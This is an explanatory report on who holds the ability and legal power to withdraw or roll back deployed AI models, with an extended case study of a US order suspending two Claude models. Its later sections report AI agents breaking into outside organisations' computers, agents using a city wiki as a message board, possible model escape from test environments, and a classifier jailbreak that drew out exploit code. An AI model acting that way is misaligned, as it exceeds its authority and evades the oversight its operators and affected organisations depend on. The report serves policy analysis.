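# Who Holds Authority to Withdraw or Roll Back a Deployed AI Model

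## What does it mean to withdraw an AI model, and who is able to do it?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that a company sets by training it. A model is deployed once people put it to real use. Deployed models sometimes turn out to be dangerous or faulty, and somebody may then try to withdraw them, which means taking them out of use for everyone or only for some users. Besides governments, three kinds of organisation are involved in withdrawal. The developer trains the model and controls its versions. The deployer uses it in its own work or service, as a hospital does when it runs a model over patient records. The host serves or distributes a model that another company made, as cloud platforms and repositories of downloadable weights do. One company can have several of these roles.

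In January 2026 nearly all of them had a reason to act on the same model. People were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children, and researchers had counted thousands of such images an hour. On Friday 9 January, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, Nolan (2026) reported. The restriction applied on X, the social network with Grok built in, but TechSpot pointed out that non-subscribers could still make images in the separate Grok app. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. They were the first countries to do so, according to Ng and Tarigan (2026). California opened an investigation, and 28 civil society groups asked Apple and Google to ban Grok and X from their app stores, Channels TV (2026) reported. xAI could change the model everywhere, while X could have removed it from the network.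 The app stores could have stopped new installations, and a government could cut access inside its own borders.

### Ability, power, duty and evidence

Different organisations often hold the technical ability, legal power and legal duty to withdraw an AI model, and the evidence that it is faulty. Technical ability means control over the machines or accounts through which the model runs. Legal power is the right, under a statute or contract, to order a withdrawal or carry one out. Legal duty is an obligation to act, such as the one EU law places on developers of high-risk systems that break its rules. The evidence consists of the logs, complaints and test results that reveal the fault.

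The power to block a model, the evidence that it is faulty and the ability to change it can belong to different parties. Malaysia's government had power over Malaysian networks but did not control xAI's servers. Amazon Bedrock is a service through which customers of the cloud company AWS use other companies' models. The developers of those models do not receive customers' prompts or the models' answers, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. If a hospital using Bedrock catches a model inventing a diagnosis, it has evidence that the developer lacks, but the developer is the one who could retrain the model.

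In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) makes similar distinctions between what can be interrupted, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. He then examined about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded independently under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems (AI that takes actions by itself, such as running code or moving money). The percentages are rough because known incidents are not a fair sample of all failures. The difference still matters for rule-makers, because a new legal power to stop a system does little if nobody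 has the technical means to use it.

### From limits to removal

Withdrawal comes in degrees. The mildest is to restrict who can use the model, by banning particular accounts or allowing only users on an approved list. This works only if the company can tell its users apart. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. A capability limit lets users keep access but restricts what the model does for them, for example by filtering out dangerous answers or blocking web browsing. Rollback replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. Suspension takes the model offline with the prospect of a return. Permanent removal ends its use, and in the extreme case the developer destroys the weights.

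An early statement of the idea came from three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and sorted the available measures into five groups:

- restrictions on users;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features;
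- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, which runs from removing the model from the market to powering off the machines and destroying the model.

Rollback has no heading of its own in this scheme, although the paper mentions it.

Developers need so many grades of withdrawal because they will hesitate to use a full shutdown if it is their only option. A shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model, and the paper warns that in some industries it could cost lives. In one of the paper's imagined cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users find that they can now run autonomous agents on the model. Somebody uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved, safety-critical customers such as emergency services, and lifts it months later,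 after finding the culprits. Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, too soon for many other products to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to become more hesitant as models were built into more products, so they advised them to write the right to make such corrections into their contracts beforehand.

Some forms of withdrawal have become ordinary practice. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, describes Anthropic's written procedure for slowing, then suspending, then terminating a customer's access, and OpenAI's published notices before it retires a model. These are procedures on paper, and most of them deal with misbehaving customers or ageing versions rather than the harder case of a model that is itself defective.

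The EU's AI Act, which calls the developer the "provider", distinguishes between withdrawal and recall, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as a measure to prevent a system in the supply chain "being made available on the market". Recall means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or "disabling the use" of it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which includes amendments from a later law called the Digital Omnibus, gives the same two definitions. If a company stops selling hospitals a program that ranks emergency patients, that is a withdrawal, and hospitals that already have the program can keep using it. If the company disables the program in those hospitals, that is a recall. There is almost no difference when a model runs only on the developer's servers, since closing the service does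 both. The difference matters when copies are on other people's machines, because ending the supply leaves those copies working. Both definitions cover AI systems, meaning the finished products, and not the general-purpose models inside them.

Outside EU law, "recall" has a slightly wider meaning. It is a formal action that either removes a product already in users' hands or corrects it where it is. "Withdrawal" without qualification keeps its general sense and covers both of the EU's measures.

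### Four ways of releasing a model

Who has the technical ability to stop a model depends mostly on how the developer chose to release it.

| Way of release | Who can stop the model | How quickly | Which copies survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Within hours of a decision | Only the developer's stored copy |
| Cloud host | The host; the developer by going through the host | Depends on the contract and on the host's cooperation | Copies with other hosts |
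| Copy on the customer's machines | The customer | As soon as the customer chooses | Every installed copy, until the customer deletes it |
| Open weights | Each holder, for its own copy | A repository can remove its page quickly; the copies have no common switch | All downloaded, reposted and modified copies |

A developer that runs the model on its own service has the most control over withdrawing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its example of a reversible release. Even a developer with this much control has to cut off every way of accessing the model, as the Grok app showed.

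A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud depends on that company to withdraw it there. AWS runs each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter, so a developer who wants a model off Bedrock has to ask AWS to remove it or rely on a contract that obliges AWS to do so. *Beyond Training* notes that Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, has special terms on consent and revocation for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. The host can also drop a model without any finding of fault. When Google rearranged its coding tool Antigravity in late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-OSS disappeared from the tool's list of models, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌Antigravity转向多模型协作* (2026). GPT-OSS remained available elsewhere.

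A developer has less control over a copy that the customer runs inside its own closed environment. Anthropic told a US appeals court in 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed its model, the company has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because the government was calling the company a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that it kept access to the model. By late August the government had backed away from that theory. A developer in this position can still refuse to supply updates or end the contract, but the copy keeps running.

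#### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable", and later events have supported that judgment.

The clearest case is Gemma, Google's family of small models. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. On 31 October Google removed it from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to programmers through its API, according to VentureBeat. Blackburn replied that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, so the model "has not been contained". Her letter, in Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), is political advocacy, but she was right about the mechanics. She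 put the model's downloads at more than 200 million. In August 2026 Google's own announcement, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026), reported one billion for the family. Developers had also published more than 100,000 variants, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (2026). A download is not a running copy, and many of these must be repeats or abandoned experiments, but nobody has a list of the copies in use.

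Milder measures also fail once a model's weights have been released. A developer can ship filters with the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can switch the filters off, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that users have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Delisting a model from a repository such as Hugging Face does not remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere.

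Delisting a model may still reduce its use, and how much probably depends on the model's size. The smallest Gemma runs on a phone, so removing its download page hardly affects existing users. The largest open models need expensive servers, and most people use them through a handful of hosting companies. If all those companies stopped offering a model, ordinary use would fall sharply. A determined group with its own hardware would keep running it, so this would do little to prevent deliberate misuse by such a group.

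Other tools help find copies but do not stop them. Researchers can infer which base model a variant descends from, or hide a watermark in the weights that persists through modification, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Responsibility may also shift to a company that modifies a model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, examine when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider under EU law, with a provider's obligations. A regulator could then have a company to deal with for that variant, but not for the others. Developers need to exercise control before release, so the framework recommends opening access in stages, which lets the developer watch how people use the model while it can still halt the release.

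### When there is nothing to roll back to

Rollback removes the faulty version while keeping the service running, but it requires an earlier version that is available, sound, and compatible with whatever people have built since.

The simplest obstacle to going back is that the old version may no longer be available. Companies retire old versions to free computing power for new ones. In the same rearrangement of Antigravity, Google dropped two of its own models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, after about a week's notice. A programmer who finds a fault in a newer Gemini there can no longer switch back to either. The developer is usually better placed than the deployer, because it can remove a model from a menu without deleting it, and so may be able to restore the model long after the deployer has lost access. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then reinstated it when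 users objected, according to VentureBeat.

The earlier version may also share the fault, which is why O'Brien and colleagues include removing previous versions in their shutdown category. In their example, attackers discover a new way of wording prompts that defeats a company's filters. If the older version relies on the same filters, going back to it does not help and may bring back weaknesses that were fixed in the newer one.

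Rolling back a model can also require restoring parts of the product around it. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts drug sales, requires the operator to keep the old model together with its matching data definitions and calibration settings, because the model file alone will not reproduce the earlier service. Agents are harder to roll back because they store memories and call outside tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that going back may require an old snapshot of the memory and the old versions of the tools. Both papers give engineering advice and do not measure how often rollbacks fail this way. The problem is familiar from ordinary software, though, and it gets worse the longer a new version has been in service.

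Rolling back a model does not undo what it has already done. An agent may have sent payments or deleted files. *AI Debris* (2026), which studies what failed systems leave behind, also lists biased decisions and the working habits staff have formed around the tool. If a faulty model has turned down loan applicants for a month, restoring the previous version will not reopen their applications. Someone at the lender has to find and review those decisions, because the lender, not the developer, has the records.

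## What can regulators order today?

As of early December 2026, authorities in the EU can order some AI products off the market. The European Commission can also request the withdrawal of a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. No US federal body has comparable power over AI models as such. Regulators have barely used the new EU powers. The orders that have taken AI services away from users were based on data protection and export laws instead.

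The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. In the provisions below, "withdraw" has its narrow EU meaning, to end supply.

| Provision | What it does | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | The developer of a high-risk system must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | The deployer must suspend use and report the risk | Without undue delay | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
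| Article 79 | A national authority can require correction, withdrawal or recall, and then act itself | At most 15 working days for the company to comply | 2 August 2026, for rules already in force |
| Articles 75 to 75d | The Commission's AI Office has similar powers over systems that a developer builds on its own model | Set in each decision | 2 August 2026, for rules already in force |
| Article 93 | The Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | None | 2 August 2026 |

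### High-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it has a listed sensitive use, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. Article 20, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places the main duty on the developer of such a system. A developer with "reason to consider" that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The developer chooses among the four measures, so a company whose hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants could release a corrected version without switching the software off.

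Article 26 gives the deployer less choice. If an employer has reason to think that the software poses such a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the software and inform the developer and the authority. This duty covers only the employer's own use. Other employers with the same software can keep using it until they notice the problem or the developer or an authority acts.

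The national authority's procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 79*:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act. This step has no deadline.
2. If the authority finds a breach, it requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It sets the period, which cannot exceed 15 working days and may be shorter under the law for that type of product.
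3. If the company does not do enough, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system too.

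The authority's measure already applies in the first country during the three months, so that period does not delay withdrawal there. The initial evaluation is more likely to cause delay. The authority must act faster after a serious incident, taking appropriate measures within seven days of the developer's report, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*.

Much of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Articles 20 and 26 along with the technical requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply to the listed sensitive uses from December 2027 and to regulated products from August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must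 comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs hiring software in 2026 may therefore never come under either duty if the software's design does not change significantly.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2026, but an authority can act under it only if there is a breach. The grounds in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* include breaches of the Act's bans, transparency rules and requirements for high-risk systems. An authority can act today against a system that manipulates people illegally or a chatbot that does not disclose it is a machine. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so an authority could not use the Act to withdraw a hiring program merely because it was inaccurate.

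Some countries may also lack an authority ready to do any of this. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their choice of single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### Chatbots built by the model's own developer

The Omnibus moved supervision of the best-known AI products from national authorities to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act. The office is now the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Instagram, YouTube and Google Search among them. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and critical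 infrastructure, as well as systems provided by police, border agencies and banks.

A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of a breach must ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach. It can then order the company to comply, and the regulation expressly provides for decisions to withdraw or recall a system. A company that disobeys faces a penalty for each day of delay, of up to 5% of its average daily turnover according to PPC Land's reading of the rule.

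Grok would probably fall under these rules if its January 2026 scandal happened again. At the time, the Commission opened an investigation into X under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, if this is foreseeable and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. The AI Office would handle the case because xAI built Grok on its own model. It could order the service off the EU market, but it would have to issue preliminary findings first, and people would go on making images in the meantime.

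### General-purpose models: a request with a fine behind it

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, is the only enforcer for the models themselves. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as a sequence. Under Article 91, it can require documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code. Article 93 then lets it request measures. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so the Office cannot yet enforce the rules against those models.

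Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer meet its obligations on matters such as documentation and copyright, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or an AI escaping human control. A request to withdraw has no such condition and need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the wording allows the Commission to make one before it has finished an evaluation. A developer would probably challenge such a request as disproportionate, so in practice the Commission is likely to want the evaluation anyway.

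A company that fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93 can be fined under Article 101, so "request" is closer in force to the "require" of Article 79 than it sounds. Few companies would feel free to refuse. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Article 93 has two weaknesses. It sets no deadline for the Commission to make a request or for the developer to comply, and it does not let the Commission block a model directly, as a national authority can block a system under Article 79. A developer willing to risk the fine could keep its model available while it argued in court. The daily penalties fall under the rules on systems, so the Commission might get faster results by acting against a developer's chatbot than against the model inside it. This would not affect other companies' products built on the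 same model.

#### Talking first

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. The dialogue is optional, so the Office can skip it in an emergency.

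The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal talks with developers, known as technical compliance dialogues, a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Talks may well be the quickest way to get a dangerous model withdrawn, since a developer that runs its own service can act within hours once it agrees, but they work badly when the developer does not agree. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company shared it in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission could not threaten fines at that time, but since August, blocking an evaluation has been punishable in itself.

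Talks also leave little public record. If a developer withdraws a feature after a call from EU regulators, outsiders may never learn of the call.

#### Has the Commission requested a withdrawal?

No request to withdraw a model had become public by early December 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office's first formal step, on 24 August, was to send developers questions headed "Simple request for information". The questions covered security, copyright and other topics. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

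However, the Commission has talked about withdrawing models. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers. When a journalist asked on 11 September whether the Act gave the Commission any means to respond, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

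Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October, after the same incidents, that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a developer's test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. A model that escapes during testing may not be on the market, in which case it cannot be withdrawn in the EU sense, however dangerous it is.

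The Commission also depends on developers for much of its evidence. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay". In one case, OpenAI's agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September, but its leadership had known for weeks, according to reporting that Cornelißen cites. Regnier would not say when OpenAI's incident report had arrived. The AI Office has few staff to look for incidents itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. A study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

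### What developers have promised under the Code of Practice

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting their duties. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is the best-known company to refuse.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, each signatory decides in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept from its models. If a model exceeds that level, or is about to, the signatory must bring the risk back down before continuing. The measures include withholding the release, restricting access, and withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary. The commitment applies without a regulator's request, so on paper it takes effect earlier than Article 93. However, the developer both sets the limit and judges whether its model has exceeded it, so a company that sets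 a generous limit can comply with the code without ever withdrawing a model.

The code is stricter about reporting. Signatories must send the AI Office a first report within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These reports can give the Commission early evidence for a withdrawal request, provided the developer recognises that the incident is reportable.

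### The United States

No US statute gives a federal body the power to recall an AI model because it is defective or dangerous. Five researchers at the Institute for Law & AI searched existing law for powers that could be used on the most advanced models. Their paper, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), concludes, in short, that the government could not license the hardware for such models, their creation and their spread without new legislation. Licensing is a bigger task than recall, but a recall power would have to come from much the same statutes.

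Export controls are the most usable of these powers. The government can require a licence before a company exports software or data, and in June 2026 it used an export-control directive against two of Anthropic's models. Emergency economic powers allow sanctions on people and companies. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president seize or shut down electronic "devices" in a national emergency. These might include servers, though Bullock and colleagues thought the section's use unlikely. All these laws depend on foreign access or a national emergency, so none offers an ordinary procedure for a model that gives patients wrong advice.

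In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about its face recognition and about deleting their pictures. The settlement required the company to delete the models it had built from those pictures. The removal was permanent, but it followed an investigation into deception, and the FTC would have to prove similar misconduct each time. Sector regulators also have authority over AI in the products they oversee, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

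The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is the federal body that knows most about dangerous capabilities in AI models. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and publishes some of its findings. It has no statutory power to make a company hand over or withdraw a model, but it can speed up repairs. In 2025 it found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That depended on OpenAI's willingness to give CAISI access and act on its findings.

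Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for stronger federal oversight on 24 September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

#### California and New York

The two main state laws on frontier models (the most capable ones) require reporting but leave withdrawal to the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per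 violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a usual reporting deadline of 72 hours.

Both states considered going further. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers build in the ability to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban. In either state, a developer that reports a dangerous incident on time has met its reporting duty even if it leaves the model running.

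### Orders under data protection law

The clearest European example of a regulator cutting off access to a chatbot predates the AI Act's enforcement powers. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages, and ChatGPT had recently leaked some users' details. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

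The order worked within a day for two reasons. EU data protection law lets an authority limit processing at once and investigate afterwards, a power Article 93 does not provide. OpenAI also ran the service itself and could block most users in Italy, although some got round the block with software that hid their location. The order left people in Italy without ChatGPT for four weeks, over faults that had little to do with whether the model's answers were dangerous.

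The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It asked the company for information on 28 January 2025, and the next day DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had left the stores a day before the order, but people who had already installed it could still use it, and the website stayed reachable. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, so Italian companies could run their own copies without sending the developer any data, and the order did not cover those copies.

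## What happened when the US government ordered two Claude models offline?

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals, and within five hours Anthropic had withdrawn both from everyone. Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that the US government had never before restricted a frontier model. The department did not publish its order, but Bloomberg printed the letter four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter gave few reasons, so much of the public detail about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the order look excessive.

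Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different protections. Mythos 5 finds and exploits weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and stop the model from answering requests that might help a cyberattack. Officials feared that a jailbreak, a way of getting past such protections, would give anyone with a Fable account the abilities of Mythos.

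The timeline below uses US Eastern time. The 5:21 pm time comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The other two times come from people who spoke to Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
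| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for a list of US organisations |
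| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

### Why an order about foreigners stopped the models for everyone

When a company in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national there, US export law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. The letter of 12 June applied the same idea to the two models. Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national could use them, including its own employees, wherever that person lived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models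 off for everyone.

Checking passports at sign-up would not have solved the problem, because many customers reach a model through their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company's internal tools or automated agents may send requests on behalf of foreign staff. Anthropic would have needed each business customer to vouch for its own people. The partial clearance two weeks later worked roughly this way, with Commerce approving a list of organisations and letting their foreign employees use Mythos 5 as well. If the first order had included such a list, Anthropic might have been able to keep part of the service running.

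The ban on foreign employees also risked slowing the repair because, as Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, it could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction.

Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could switch to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. Switching still took work for companies that had built Fable 5 into their products. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for tools that still called the suspended models, and to check whether a replacement met their own validation and data rules.

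### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also hosts its models. In the days after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers stress-testing the model found prompts that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, the government heard almost by accident, when Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else and they sent him to Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

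Anthropic responded by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through.

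Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report gave attackers little they could not already get. It is weaker evidence of what else the technique might have unlocked. A classifier that misses a harmless request could also miss a harmful one, and a miss matters more when the model has Mythos's abilities than when it has Haiku's. Somebody would have to try the same technique on serious attacks to settle this. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.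 It also reported that outside testers, including the US government, had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick's department therefore had experts who could have judged the Amazon report, but it is unclear whether he had their opinion before he signed the letter.

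#### Other reasons for the order

The Amazon report may have triggered the order without being the only reason for it. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Relations over Mythos had also worsened before Fable came out. The government had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan describe. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before 9 June.

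Weeks earlier, Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos at the government's request, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. That withdrawal affected one customer and needed no formal order.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model and that the company refused. An unnamed senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Sources on Anthropic's side gave a different account. One told Axios that a national security threat was mentioned on the 1 pm call, but no details were given. Another, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'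 triggered export controls on latest AI models*, denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

These accounts are closer than they sound. Anthropic told officials that the finding was minor and that other models could do the same, and people who considered it a serious threat could easily have heard that as a refusal. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before the government did, but Anthropic had no written statement of what the government thought the flaw made possible or what fix would be enough.

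The two sides also have different accounts of the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Axios was given a weaker version, in which Anthropic notified the government several times and the government did not object. The difference matters if Washington wants developers to submit their models for voluntary testing, because developers gain little from taking part if officials can disregard the result.

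### What standard did the government apply?

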